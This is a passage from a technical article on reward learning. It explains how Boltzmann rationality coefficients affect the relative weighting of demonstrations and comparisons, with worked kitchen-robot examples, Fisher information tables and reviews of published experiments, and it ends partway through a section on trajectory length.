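# Rationality coefficients and the weighting of demonstrations against comparisons in reward learning

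## Boltzmann-rational choice as a shared model of demonstrations and comparisons

Reward learning is the part of machine learning in which a program infers its goal from human behaviour. The goal is expressed as a reward function, which assigns a number to everything the program might do, with higher numbers for better behaviour. Designers can write this function by hand, but it is hard to get right. For example, a robot arm may have to balance efficient motion against its distance from a table and a nearby person. If a designer raises the weight on efficiency, the arm may move smoothly in one room but pass too close to the person in another.

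Demonstrations and comparisons are two common ways for people to supply the missing information. In a demonstration, a person called the demonstrator shows the desired behaviour from start to finish, by guiding the arm, driving the route or playing the game. In a comparison, a person called the comparer looks at two pieces of behaviour and says which is better. The same person can fill both roles. Learning a reward from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning goes the other way, from a reward to behaviour.

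People make mistakes in both demonstrations and comparisons. A driver may miss a turn, or a tired judge may pick the worse of two clips. A program learning from them therefore needs a model of how people's behavior depends, with some noise, on a reward function. If one model covers both sources, the program can pool them. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, set out such a model for demonstrations, comparisons and eight or so other kinds of feedback.

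### Choice set, grounding function and coefficient

In Jeon and colleagues' framework, reward-rational implicit choice, every piece of feedback is a choice from a set of options, called the choice set, C, and the person tends to choose options with higher reward. For a comparison, C contains the two trajectories on the screen, where a trajectory is the whole course of a behaviour from start to finish. For a demonstration, the person isn't given a list of options, so Jeon and colleagues take C to be every trajectory the person could have shown. This is why the name includes "implicit". They warn that the learner never observes an implicit choice set and may get it wrong.

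A reward function applies only to trajectories, but people also press buttons and speak sentences. The grounding function, ψ, maps each option a person could choose to a trajectory. In demonstrations and comparisons, the options are already trajectories, so ψ leaves them unchanged. But when a person watching a robot can either switch it off or do nothing, ψ maps switching it off to the trajectory in which the robot stays where it is until time runs out, and doing nothing to the trajectory the robot was about to complete. Pressing the button thus becomes a comparison between two trajectories. When an option fits many trajectories, as an instruction like "avoid the rug" does, ψ gives a probability distribution over them and the model uses their average reward.

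The probability that a person with reward function r chooses option c is then

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))), with the sum running over every option c′ in C.

Researchers call a person who chooses in this way Boltzmann-rational, after the distribution of the same form in physics. The number β is the rationality coefficient, and its inverse, 1/β, is the temperature. A high temperature means noisy choice. The ratio of two options' probabilities is exp(β × the difference in their rewards), so each extra unit of reward multiplies the odds by e^β. Because only differences in reward matter, adding ten to every reward changes no probability, which is one reason feedback does not determine a single reward function. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) removes this freedom to add a constant, for comparisons, by assuming that the learner already knows the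 reward of one reference action.

### The two likelihoods

Write ξ for a trajectory and Ξ for the set of all trajectories. The probability that a comparer prefers ξ₁ to ξ₂ is

P(ξ₁ | r) = exp(β · r(ξ₁)) / [exp(β · r(ξ₁)) + exp(β · r(ξ₂))],

and the probability that a demonstrator shows ξ_D is

P(ξ_D | r) = exp(β · r(ξ_D)) / Σ exp(β · r(ξ)), with the sum running over every ξ in Ξ.

The numerators have the same form, and the denominators differ only in that a comparison sums over two options and a demonstration sums over all of them. The comparison formula reduces to a logistic function of the reward difference, which is easy to compute, whereas the sum for a demonstration may have infinitely many terms. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) gives this as the reason the framework's treatment of demonstrations is "not generally directly applicable".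 In practice, researchers approximate the sum, for example by sampling.

A small example shows what β does. Suppose a robot can carry a cup across a kitchen by only three routes: A goes round the table (reward 1), B brushes past a chair (reward 0.5) and C crosses a wet patch of floor (reward 0). With β = 1, the probability that a demonstrator shows A is e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰·⁵ + e⁰) = 2.718 / 5.367, or 0.506. The probabilities for B and C are calculated in the same way.

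| β | Shows A | Shows B | Shows C | Prefers A to B | Prefers A to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 | 0.622 | 0.731 |
| 5 | 0.918 | 0.075 | 0.006 | 0.924 | 0.993 |

At β = 0 the rewards drop out of the formula and the person picks at random, so a learner that assumes this value can infer nothing about the rewards from the person's choices. At β = 1 the demonstrator takes an inferior route about half the time. At β = 5 she rarely does, and the comparer almost never prefers the route over the wet floor to the one around the table.

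As β grows without limit, the best option takes all the probability (tied options share it), and feedback becomes a set of inequalities. A comparison now means r(ξ₁) ≥ r(ξ₂), and a demonstration means r(ξ_D) ≥ r(ξ) for every other trajectory. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this on a grid with a rug in the middle, where the reward is a weighted sum of three features: staying off the rug, keeping it clean and reaching the goal. A comparison between two paths that both reach the goal rules out every reward function that favours walking on the rug, but it doesn't constrain the weight on reaching the goal. A demonstration also rules out the reward functions that count reaching the goal as bad, because some of the paths the demonstrator could have chosen don't reach it. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses this limit throughout, since it turns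 every kind of feedback into the same sort of linear constraint. However, the limit leaves no room for mistakes. If the comparer in the kitchen once picks C over A by mistake, the learner discards the true reward function for good, whereas at β = 5 the same mistake would only have made that function less probable.

### Why the exponential form

Many other formulas would also make better options more likely. Jeon and colleagues justify this one by starting from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, meaning they settle for an option that is good enough. They formalize this by requiring the person's expected reward to equal the best available reward minus a fixed shortfall, ε.

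That condition alone doesn't determine the probabilities. Suppose the shortfall in the kitchen is 0.34, so the demonstrator earns 0.66 on average. She might show A 66 per cent of the time and C the other 34 per cent, and never B. But adopting that model means claiming that she avoids B, and the average gives no evidence for that. Under the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957, we choose the most spread-out distribution that meets the condition. Entropy measures the spread as H = −Σ p log p, where p runs over the probabilities of the options. The distribution without B has an entropy of 0.64, while the row for β = 1 in the table has the same average reward and an entropy of 1.02, the highest possible for that average.

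In the general case, we maximise H subject to the constraints that the probabilities sum to one and that Σ p·r equals the best reward minus ε. We give each constraint a Lagrange multiplier and call the one on reward β. Setting the derivative with respect to each p to zero gives log p = β·r + a constant, so p is proportional to exp(β·r). The rationality coefficient is therefore the multiplier on the reward constraint, and the shortfall ε determines its value.

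A larger shortfall means a smaller β because expected reward rises with β. (The slope is the variance of the reward under the choice probabilities, which is positive unless all options are equally good.) In the kitchen example, β = 5 corresponds to a shortfall of 0.04, β = 1 to 0.34, and β = 0 to 0.5, which is the shortfall of someone who chooses at random. β would be negative for a person who did worse than chance and infinite for one who always chose a best option.

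The derivation shows what to assume about a person's choices when we know only her average shortfall in reward. It is not evidence that people choose this way. It also does not give a value for β, because a designer who does not know how rational a demonstrator is will seldom know her average shortfall.

### Where the model comes from

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the two-option case of this formula in 1952, long before reward learning, as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. In their model, each item has a positive score and wins with probability equal to its score divided by the sum of the two scores. Writing each score as exp(β·r) gives the comparison likelihood above.

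Duncan Luce derived the rule for any number of options in the late 1950s from an axiom about consistency. As Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021) state it in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, the probability of choosing option a from a set must equal the probability of choosing something in a smaller set that contains a, times the probability of choosing a from that smaller set. The odds between two options therefore do not depend on what else is on offer. Luce proved that a person who satisfies the axiom, and who never rejects either member of a pair with certainty, must choose each option with probability proportional to exp(α), where α is a number attached to that option. Reward-learning researchers interpret α as β times the reward. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also recall a second way to derive the formula. A person follows the same rule if they always take the option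 with the highest utility but their sense of each utility carries an independent random error from a type I extreme value distribution, which has a bell-like shape. The noise level is then the temperature.

Ramachandran and Amir first applied the Boltzmann-rational model to demonstrations in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). They modelled each action separately, assuming that an expert in state s takes action a with probability proportional to exp(α·Q). Here Q is the expected total reward from taking a and acting optimally from then on, and α is their symbol for the rationality coefficient, which they described as the "degree of confidence" in the expert's ability to choose well. They also assumed that the expert follows one fixed policy, so they could multiply the probabilities of all the observed actions and use Bayes' theorem to obtain a probability for each candidate reward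 function. For simplicity, they treated α as a given parameter rather than inferring it along with the reward, although they acknowledged in a footnote that the evidence depends on it.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the exponential rule to whole paths rather than single actions. In their example, three equally good routes lead from one place to another. One splits off at the first fork, and the other two separate later. A model of single actions splits the probability evenly at each fork, so the first route gets 50 per cent and the other two get 25 per cent each. A model of whole paths gives each route a third. On about 13,000 trips by Pittsburgh taxi drivers, excluding those that were too short, cyclic or noisy, the whole-path model predicted routes that shared 78.8 per cent of their distance with the routes the drivers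 took, against 77.3 per cent for the action model. Ziebart and colleagues report that this small gain is statistically significant. Their formula has no separate coefficient, which amounts to fixing β at 1, as many later methods also do.

Both versions are still in use. Jeon and colleagues use whole trajectories in their main formula and give the action-level version in a footnote. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* models demonstrations action by action and comparisons over whole trajectories, with the same β for both.

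### One likelihood for both sources

To learn from several pieces of feedback at once, Jeon and colleagues multiply their probabilities. For n pieces, which may be of different types, the joint likelihood is

P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = Π P(cᵢ | r, Cᵢ, βᵢ), with the product running over i = 1, …, n.

Each piece of feedback has its own choice set, grounding and coefficient βᵢ. When all demonstrations share one coefficient, β_D, and all comparisons share another, β_C, the expression becomes a product of demonstration terms times a product of comparison terms.

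In the kitchen example, suppose the learner is deciding between the true reward function and a rival that swaps the rewards of A and B. It sees a demonstration of A and a comparison in which A beats C, and it sets both coefficients to 1. The probability of this evidence is 0.506 × 0.731 = 0.370 under the true function and 0.307 × 0.622 = 0.191 under the rival. If the learner initially gave the two functions equal probability, it now gives the true one 66 per cent.

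Multiplying the likelihoods is valid only if the pieces of feedback are conditionally independent given the reward, meaning that once the reward function is fixed, one piece carries no information about another. Jeon and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable when the learner decides what to ask for, such as demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards. It fails when the person can choose among several types of feedback, because the choice of type also carries information about the reward. Someone who switches a robot off when she could have nudged it onto a better path has implied that no nudge would have been good enough. Jeon and colleagues model this with another Boltzmann choice, between types of feedback, with its own coefficient β₀.

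β₀ is the only coefficient for which they test the effect of assuming a wrong value. In simulation, a learner that assumed people choose the type of feedback sensibly lost a good deal of reward when the simulated people chose it at random. When they chose at least moderately sensibly, a wrong value of β₀ barely changed what the learner believed.

The paper gives no rule for setting the rationality coefficients βᵢ. Its experiment with demonstrations and comparisons used eight grid worlds, four for training and four for testing. At each of ten steps, an algorithm asked a simulated person for whichever demonstration or comparison it expected to eliminate the most candidate reward functions. Demonstrations were the better request early on and comparisons later, and the mixture led to less regret (true reward lost by acting on the learned reward instead of the true one) than demonstrations alone.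 But the experiment used hard constraints, the limit of infinite β, and a simulated person who made no errors. Under those conditions the two sources can never disagree, so the experiment did not need a rule for weighting them.

Rationality coefficients are harder to set for real people than for simulated ones. *MAVRL* (2026), a method for learning from several types of feedback, gives its simulated demonstrators and comparers separate coefficients, which is easy because the experimenter generates the data. For learning from human choices, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the standard practice as treating the coefficient β as a fixed parameter for the overall noisiness of the feedback, so the designer has to pick its value.

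## How a coefficient sets the influence of a source

To choose β_D and β_C, a designer needs to know how each coefficient affects the learned reward. This is hard to see from the joint likelihood, because each coefficient appears both in an exponential and in the sum that normalises it. The gradient of the log-likelihood and the Fisher information make the effect clearer. The gradient gives the direction and strength with which one piece of feedback pushes the reward, and the Fisher information measures how precisely a body of feedback determines it.

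Both are easiest to calculate when the reward is linear in features. A feature is something measurable about a trajectory, such as its length or how close it comes to a person. If φ(ξ) is the list of a trajectory's features, the reward is r(ξ) = θ·φ(ξ), which multiplies each feature by a parameter in θ and adds up the results. Learning the reward then means estimating θ. The kitchen example needs only one feature, a safety score of 1 for route A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C. Setting θ = 1 gives the same rewards as before.

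### The gradient of each source

The log-probability of a demonstration ξ_D is

β_D θ·φ(ξ_D) − log Σ exp(β_D θ·φ(ξ)), with the sum running over every ξ in Ξ.

Differentiating the second term with respect to θ gives β_D times the average of φ under the model's own probabilities. With E[φ] for that average, the gradient is

β_D (φ(ξ_D) − E[φ]).

A demonstration pushes θ towards features whose counts in the demonstration exceed their expected counts under the model. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the gradient for β_D = 1 as the feature counts of the demonstrations minus the expected counts. *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the same difference for policies that choose one action at a time, and adds that the log-likelihood is concave. Gradient ascent therefore cannot get stuck at a local maximum lower than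 the global one.

For a comparison, let Δφ be the features of the preferred trajectory minus those of the other one, Δr = θ·Δφ the reward difference, and σ the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). The log-probability is log σ(β_C Δr), and its gradient is

β_C (1 − σ(β_C Δr)) Δφ.

This is the demonstration formula applied to a choice set of two. The factor 1 − σ(β_C Δr) is the probability the model assigned to the opposite answer, so a surprising answer changes θ much more than an expected one.

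In the kitchen example, this depends strongly on the coefficient. Suppose the learner's current estimate is θ = 1. If it assumes β = 1, a comparison in which A beats C pushes θ up by 0.27, and one in which C beats A pushes it down by 0.73. If it assumes β = 5, the same two answers push θ up by 0.03 and down by 4.97. Offsetting one mistake then takes about 148 correct answers, compared with fewer than three at β = 1. The ratio of the larger push to the smaller is always exp(β·Δr), the odds that the model gives to the better option.

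The joint log-likelihood reaches its peak where the pushes from both sources cancel:

β_D Σ (φ(ξ_D) − E[φ]) + β_C Σ (1 − σ(β_C Δr)) Δφ = 0,

with the first sum running over the demonstrations and the second over the comparisons. Each coefficient does two jobs in this equation. It multiplies the push of its source, and it also sits inside E[φ] or σ, where it determines what the model expects people to do.

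### Fisher information

The Fisher information of a choice is the squared gradient of its log-probability, averaged over the choices that a person following the model might make. With several parameters it is a matrix, the average of the gradient times its own transpose. It is large when a small change in θ noticeably changes what the person is likely to do. Information from independent pieces of feedback adds up, and with plenty of data the inverse of the total is approximately the covariance of the errors in the best-fitting θ. With one parameter, the standard error is about 1/√(information).

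Squaring and averaging the two gradients gives

- for a comparison, β_C² σ(β_C Δr)(1 − σ(β_C Δr)) Δφ Δφᵀ;
- for a demonstration, β_D² Cov(φ), where Cov(φ) is the covariance of the features under the model's probabilities.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use the comparison formula with the coefficient at 1 to choose which pairs of language-model answers people should judge. They point out that the information from a comparison has two factors. One grows with the difference in features, and the other, σ(1 − σ), is the variance of the person's choice, which is highest when they are equally likely to choose either answer. They give the example of a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, where we learn little about either player from the result. Choosing pairs only because their predicted rewards are close ignores the first factor, while choosing pairs with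 the largest difference in predicted reward tends to make the second small. Shen and colleagues instead pick the batch whose total information matrix has the largest determinant. They report strong and stable results for this method in tests on two datasets and three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the corresponding gradient for demonstrations in which chance affects what happens after each action. It splits the total reward of a trajectory into an expected part, a part due to the demonstrator's actions and a part due to luck in how the environment responded. Only the part due to actions enters the gradient, divided by the temperature. The information therefore still grows with the square of the coefficient, apart from the effect of changes in the behaviour itself.

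We can also use information to define the "influence" of a source exactly. When the two sources roughly agree, the joint estimate is close to an average of the estimates from each source alone, weighted by each source's information. The table shows how much information about θ one piece of feedback carries in the kitchen when the person's true coefficient is β and the true θ is 1.

| β | Demonstration | Comparison of A and C | Comparison of A and B |
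|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0017 | 0.0025 | 0.0006 |
| 0.2 | 0.0066 | 0.0099 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 0.148 | 0.197 | 0.059 |
| 2 | 0.424 | 0.420 | 0.197 |
| 5 | 0.578 | 0.166 | 0.438 |
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.005 | 0.166 |

At low β, choices are close to random whatever the rewards are. The variance of an answer therefore stays near its maximum of 1/4, and the covariance of the features stays near its value for a uniform choice. The information then grows roughly as β², so doubling the coefficient roughly quadruples it. Between β = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the information from a demonstration rises by a factor of 3.99 and that from a comparison of A and C by 3.97. A hundred comparisons from a person with β = 0.2 thus give about as much information as 400 from a person with β = 0.1.

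For a given pair, the information from a comparison is proportional to x²σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), where x = β·Δr. Setting the derivative to zero gives x·tanh(x/2) = 2, so the information stops growing at x ≈ 2.4, where the comparer picks the better option about 92 per cent of the time. At larger x, the answer becomes so predictable that it barely depends on the exact size of θ. To estimate θ in the kitchen example with a standard error of 0.2, a learner needs about 127 comparisons of A and C at β = 1, 57 at β = 2.4 and roughly 5,500 at β = 10.

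A learner that chooses its own questions can avoid much of this loss by offering closer pairs to more reliable people. A and B differ by only half as much as A and C, so comparing them is most informative at β = 4.8 instead of 2.4. A demonstration avoids some of the loss automatically, because the demonstrator chooses among close alternatives as well as distant ones. By β = 10 she almost never chooses anything worse than the second-best option, and her demonstration carries about as much information as a comparison of A and B.

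### One source fixes only β times the reward

Both likelihoods contain β and θ only as the product βθ. If a comparer prefers A to C 73.1 per cent of the time, then βθ = 1, but this is consistent with both θ = 1 and β = 1, and θ = 2 and β = 0.5. More comparisons would make the estimate of the product more precise without separating β from θ. If the assumed coefficient β̂ is halved, a reward twice as large therefore fits the same data equally well.

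When a robot learns a reward from a single source, the reward's scale often doesn't matter. Doubling every reward leaves the order of the trajectories unchanged, so a robot that only looks for the best route will choose the same one. The scale matters when the robot must compare the learned reward with something that has its own scale, such as a fuel cost in known units or a threshold that the expected gain must exceed before the robot acts.

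The rule that information quadruples when the coefficient doubles applies only if the person becomes twice as reliable. If the designer doubles β̂ while the person stays the same, the scale result implies that the estimate of θ and its standard error both halve, so the estimate is as uncertain relative to its size as before.

Methods can remove the free scale by restricting θ. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) considers only rewards whose parameter vector has length 1. The reward then cannot grow or shrink to compensate for β̂, so β̂ controls how sharply the learner's beliefs concentrate on the rewards that best fit the feedback.

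With two sources, multiplying both β̂_D and β̂_C by the same factor divides θ by that factor and changes nothing else, provided that no prior or restriction fixes the size of θ. Apart from this scale, the result depends only on the coefficient ratio, β_D / β_C. Changing only one coefficient changes the ratio, and the sources then imply different reward sizes even if they implied the same size before.

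### Coefficients, loss weights and data counts

A designer who wants comparisons to matter more could raise β̂_C, multiply the log-likelihood of the comparisons by a loss weight above 1, or collect more comparisons. A loss weight w multiplies the gradient of that log-likelihood by w everywhere, so the gradient is zero in the same place and the comparisons on their own still favour the same reward. Collecting w times as many comparisons with the same proportions of answers has the same effect on the joint estimate. Raising β̂_C not only scales the gradient but also changes the model's predictions of people's answers, which changes the reward that the comparisons favour.

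In this example, the data contain equal numbers of kitchen demonstrations and comparisons of A and C. Fitting the demonstrations alone with β̂_D = 1 gives θ = 1. The comparer prefers A to C 88.1 per cent of the time, which corresponds to βθ = 2.

| Change to the treatment of comparisons | θ favoured by comparisons alone | θ favoured by both sources |
|---|---|---|
| None (β̂_C = 1, loss weight 1) | 2 | 1.48 |
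| Loss weight of 4 | 2 | 1.78 |
| Four times as many comparisons | 2 | 1.78 |
| β̂_C = 2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| β̂_C = 0.5 | 4 | 1.68 |

The loss weight moves the joint estimate towards 2, the value implied by the comparisons alone. Doubling β̂_C lowers the estimate instead, because a more reliable comparer would need a smaller reward difference to choose A so often. Halving β̂_C reduces the influence of the comparisons but raises the value they imply, and in this case the estimate rises. The robot takes route A in every row because the kitchen has only one feature. When the sources provide information about different features, the same changes can alter the trade-off between those features.

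More data and a higher loss weight also differ, even though they give the same estimate here. Collecting four times as many comparisons halves the sampling error in the estimate from those comparisons. A loss weight of 4 is equivalent to adding three copies of every comparison, which shrinks the calculated standard error without adding evidence. If a program averages the loss within each source instead of summing it, each source gets a loss weight of one over its number of data points. Additional comparisons then make the comparison term more accurate without increasing its influence.

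Statisticians have studied loss weights as power likelihoods, in which the likelihood is raised to a power w before it is combined with the prior. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, derive this as a special case of a rule for updating beliefs with any loss function. At w = 0 the data have no effect, at w = 1 the rule is ordinary Bayesian updating, and as w becomes very large the beliefs concentrate on the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the same for every positive w. Bissiri and colleagues observe that classical estimation from a loss function doesn't require choosing w, because the loss isn't combined with anything else. In their work it is combined with a prior, and if the prior is equivalent to m observations, w determines how much one new observation counts relative to those m. Reward learning from two sources has the same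 problem, but there one body of data has to be weighted against another.

If the model is right, w = 1 is the correct choice. *Assigning a value to a power likelihood in a general Bayesian model* (2017) describes ordinary Bayesian inference as learning at the correct speed in that case, and gives robustness to a wrong model as the main reason to use other powers. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) show how w = 1 can fail when the model is wrong. They fitted polynomials of up to the fiftieth degree to 100 data points, using a model that assumes equal noise everywhere. About half of the points had ordinary noise around a flat line, and the rest lay exactly on the line at a single spot. The model could represent the flat line, which was the right answer, but ordinary Bayesian updating produced an overfitted curve that predicted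 badly. With a power of about 0.4, which their algorithm chose from the data, the predictions were good.

A loss weight below 1 is thus a hedge against errors in the model, whereas a low coefficient is a claim that the person chooses noisily. The two are easy to confuse because they have the same effect in the most familiar statistical model. When errors follow a Gaussian distribution with a known variance, the log-likelihood is minus the squared error divided by twice the variance, plus a term that does not depend on the mean. Halving the variance then has the same effect as doubling the loss weight, and neither changes the best estimate of the mean. Bissiri and colleagues give a case in which their method for setting the loss weight w recovers one over twice the variance, the same factor that appears in a Gaussian likelihood. Grünwald and van Ommen add that the power to which the likelihood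 is raised and the inverse variance are interchangeable in the exponent but not in the factor in front, which matters when the variance is unknown.

In a Boltzmann model, weighting the loss is not equivalent to multiplying the coefficient, because the normalising term contains the reward. Applying a loss weight w to a choice c gives wβ·r(c) − w log Σ exp(β·r), while multiplying the coefficient by w gives wβ·r(c) − log Σ exp(wβ·r). Only the second terms differ, and this difference accounts for the opposite movements in the table.

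Bissiri and colleagues list several procedures for setting a loss weight w, without recommending one. *General Bayesian Updating and the Loss-Likelihood Bootstrap* (2017) proposes matching Fisher information. The method uses a bootstrap, which refits the model many times under random reweightings of the data, to measure how much the estimate varies. It then sets w so that the updated beliefs carry the corresponding amount of information. This could correct overconfidence in one source of feedback, but it would not fix a wrong β̂ or the wrong reward scale that the source favours because of it.

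### Which source is more informative

The experiments on this question use measures that, unlike Fisher information, are not local. Fisher information describes how well feedback separates the true θ from nearby values. In the kitchen it is zero at infinite β, because a tiny change in θ never changes anyone's choice. Yet a demonstration of A by a perfect demonstrator still rules out every negative θ. When the learner starts with a wide range of candidate rewards, it is better to measure how many of them the feedback eliminates, or how much it reduces the learner's uncertainty over the whole range.

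In the grid-world experiment that favoured demonstrations early and comparisons later, Jeon and colleagues counted the candidate reward functions that each type of feedback eliminated. Each world was a 25-by-25 grid, and the reward for a square was linear in its red, green and blue values. The algorithm could ask about ten pairs of start and goal positions in each of the four training worlds. On average across 50 true reward functions, demonstrations eliminated many candidates at first and then few more. Comparisons took more steps but achieved greater precision. Using both led to low regret in fewer steps than using comparisons alone.

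The levelling off probably occurred because an error-free demonstrator shows only the best path. Two reward functions that agree on the best path for every available start and goal produce the same demonstrations, but a comparison of two inferior paths can distinguish them if they rank those paths differently. The selection rule may also have contributed to the early preference, because it was harsher on comparisons. It scored a demonstration by the average number of candidates it would leave, and a comparison by the number left after the less helpful of its two answers. The experiment used only hard constraints, so it cannot show what happens when people make mistakes.

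Ghosal and colleagues varied β directly in 10-by-10 grid worlds with squares of four colours, some randomness in the effect of each move, and 1,000 candidate reward functions. For each type of feedback, they found the query with the highest expected information gain (the average reduction in the entropy of the learner's beliefs), assuming that the person had the same β for every type. Demonstrations were more informative at high β, but at low β the best comparison was, even though a comparer chooses between only two options and a demonstrator chooses from all possible trajectories.

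To explain the reversal, Ghosal and colleagues built a toy environment. A person cares about only one of N issues and wants it to go one of two ways, so there are 2N possible reward functions. With N = 2, for example, the issue might be speed or noise, and the person might want more or less of it. Each direction of each issue has one extreme option and K mild ones. On the issue the person cares about, the extreme option earns R₁ in the preferred direction and −R₁ in the other, while a mild option earns R₂ or −R₂. Any option on another issue earns R₃, with R₁ > R₂ > R₃ > 0. A demonstration is a choice among all the options, and a comparison is a choice between the two extreme options for one issue.

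With N = 2 and K = 4, the demonstrator has 20 options, of which 16 are mild. With R₁ = 1, R₂ = 0.5 and R₃ = 0.25, the formulas of Ghosal and colleagues give the following information gains in bits. Complete knowledge of the reward would be a gain of 2 bits.

| β | Demonstration | Comparison of two extremes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
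| 10 | 1.96 | 0.50 |

At low β, the demonstrator chooses almost at random and usually picks a mild option, which fits several reward functions about equally well. The comparison excludes the mild options, so even a noisy answer separates "more" from "less" fairly well. However, the learner does not know which issue to ask about. If it asks about noise and the person cares about speed, the answer is random, which limits the expected information gain to 1/N bits however rational the comparer is. A highly rational demonstrator reveals both the issue and the direction by choosing the right extreme option. In the example that Ghosal and colleagues plot, demonstrations become more informative than comparisons near β = 1, and the change is sharp. With the numbers above, the change happens between 2 and 3, so the crossing point depends on the environment and its reward scale, and a designer cannot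 assume it will be the same in another task.

The number of issues matters as much as β. If N = 1, there is no wrong issue to ask about, and Ghosal and colleagues note that the comparison is then better at every β as long as there are any mild options. The Fisher information of a nearly random choice also depends on the number of features. When the reward has a single feature, an even split between the feature's two extremes has the largest possible variance, so at very low β the best comparison carries at least as much information as a demonstration. But when each of ten options has its own feature, the information summed over all features is 0.9β² for a demonstration and only 0.5β² for a comparison, so comparisons are not always the better choice for noisy people.

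The advantage of comparisons also depends on choosing good questions. In the kitchen example at low β, a comparison of A and C carries 0.25β² and a demonstration carries 0.17β², but a comparison of two randomly chosen routes carries only 0.13β² on average. Ghosal and colleagues measured the best query of each type. A learner can find that query only if it already has a reasonable estimate of β, and with a poor estimate it may request the wrong kind of feedback.

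The two experiments are compatible, since Jeon and colleagues varied how much the learner already knew and Ghosal and colleagues varied how reliable the person was. Both support using demonstrations when the person is highly rational and the learner knows little. They differ on the common practice of starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons. This practice works well in the first experiment, where people make no errors, but it can waste the first queries when the demonstrator is noisy.

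Both experiments also count queries rather than the time they take. Jeon and colleagues mention that a learner could consider the burden of each type of query when choosing between them, and Ghosal and colleagues leave mental effort and time to future work. Accounting for time or effort could easily reverse a narrow lead. In the toy environment at β = 3, the demonstration gives more information per minute than the comparison only if it takes less than 1.4 times as long.

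## Whether a demonstrator's coefficient can be compared with a comparer's

Ghosal and colleagues gave the demonstrator and the comparer the same β when they measured which source is more informative, as do methods that leave both coefficients at 1. This seems to treat the person as equally rational in both tasks, in the sense that an extra unit of reward multiplies the odds of choosing an option by the same factor in each. "Equally rational" could also mean that the person picks the best option equally often, or that she loses the same amount of reward on average. These definitions would agree if the two tasks offered the same options. They can disagree widely when the tasks differ, and demonstrations and comparisons usually differ in the number of options, the length of the behaviour and sometimes the formula itself.

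### The number of options

Suppose one option is best and all the others are one unit worse. With n options, a Boltzmann-rational person picks the best with probability e^β / (e^β + n − 1). At β = 1, she picks the best of two options 73 per cent of the time and the best of 1,000 options 0.27 per cent of the time. In both cases she is 2.7 times as likely to pick the best option as any particular inferior one, but the larger set has 999 inferior options.

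For each definition of "equally rational", the table shows the coefficient that a demonstrator with 1,000 options would need to match a comparer with β = 1.

| What the two people have in common | Demonstrator's β | How often she shows the best option |
|---|---|---|
| Odds between any two options | 1 | 0.27% |
| Share of the possible improvement over random choice | 6.8 | 46% |
| Frequency of choosing the best option | 7.9 | 73% |

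In this example, the last row also equalises the average loss of reward, the shortfall ε from which Jeon and colleagues derive the coefficient. A shortfall of 0.27 corresponds to β = 1 with two options and β = 7.9 with 1,000. Their derivation therefore ties β to a shortfall within a given choice set and doesn't imply that a person keeps the same β when the set changes.

If people obeyed Luce's axiom, which says that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available, and the reward stayed the same, a coefficient measured on comparisons would also predict demonstrations. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested a simple case online by asking 77 people to choose a path around an obstacle on a small grid. One group could pass it on the left or the right by equally long paths, and 47.5 per cent went left. The other group had two more paths of the same length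 on the right. From the first group's choices, the Boltzmann model predicts that only 23 per cent of the second group would go left, but 41 per cent did. No positive β can fix this prediction, because the right-hand path was slightly more popular in the first group, and with three such paths the model keeps the left one below 25 per cent.

Bobu and colleagues propose a model, LESS, which divides the exponentiated reward of each trajectory by the density of similar trajectories around it, so that three similar paths count for about as much as one. Its prediction for the second group, 47.5 per cent, did not differ significantly from the observed result. A single choice between drawn paths is weak evidence about people who guide robot arms, but the problem is likely to be common in demonstrations because a continuous space of movements contains many near-duplicates.

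Duplicate trajectories change the learned reward only when they are spread unevenly. Copying every trajectory ten times multiplies the denominator of the demonstration formula by ten under every reward function, so the learned reward stays the same. Bobu and colleagues point out that a demonstration with many similar alternatives has a low probability even under the true reward, so the Boltzmann model learns too little from it. The model learns too much from a demonstration with few similar alternatives. Two demonstrations with the same β_D can therefore affect the learned reward by very different amounts.

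Approximating the denominator with a sample of trajectories can also create uneven density. In another experiment, 12 people guided a seven-jointed robot arm that carried a coffee mug, and Bobu and colleagues repeated the inference from each demonstration with ten different samples of alternative trajectories. In the task of keeping the mug away from a laptop, the Boltzmann results varied more between samples than the LESS results when each sample had 100 trajectories or fewer. With 300 or more, the two models were about equally consistent. When the learner pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent than LESS.

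### The length of the behaviour

Both likelihoods usually apply β to the total reward of a trajectory, so the meaning of β depends on the trajectory's length. Suppose a comparer watches two clips, one of which earns 0.1 more reward at every step. At β = 1, she prefers the better clip 73 per cent of the time if the clips last 10 steps and 96 per cent if they last 32. At 320 steps, the model predicts about one mistake in 80 trillion comparisons, which is implausible for a human judge.

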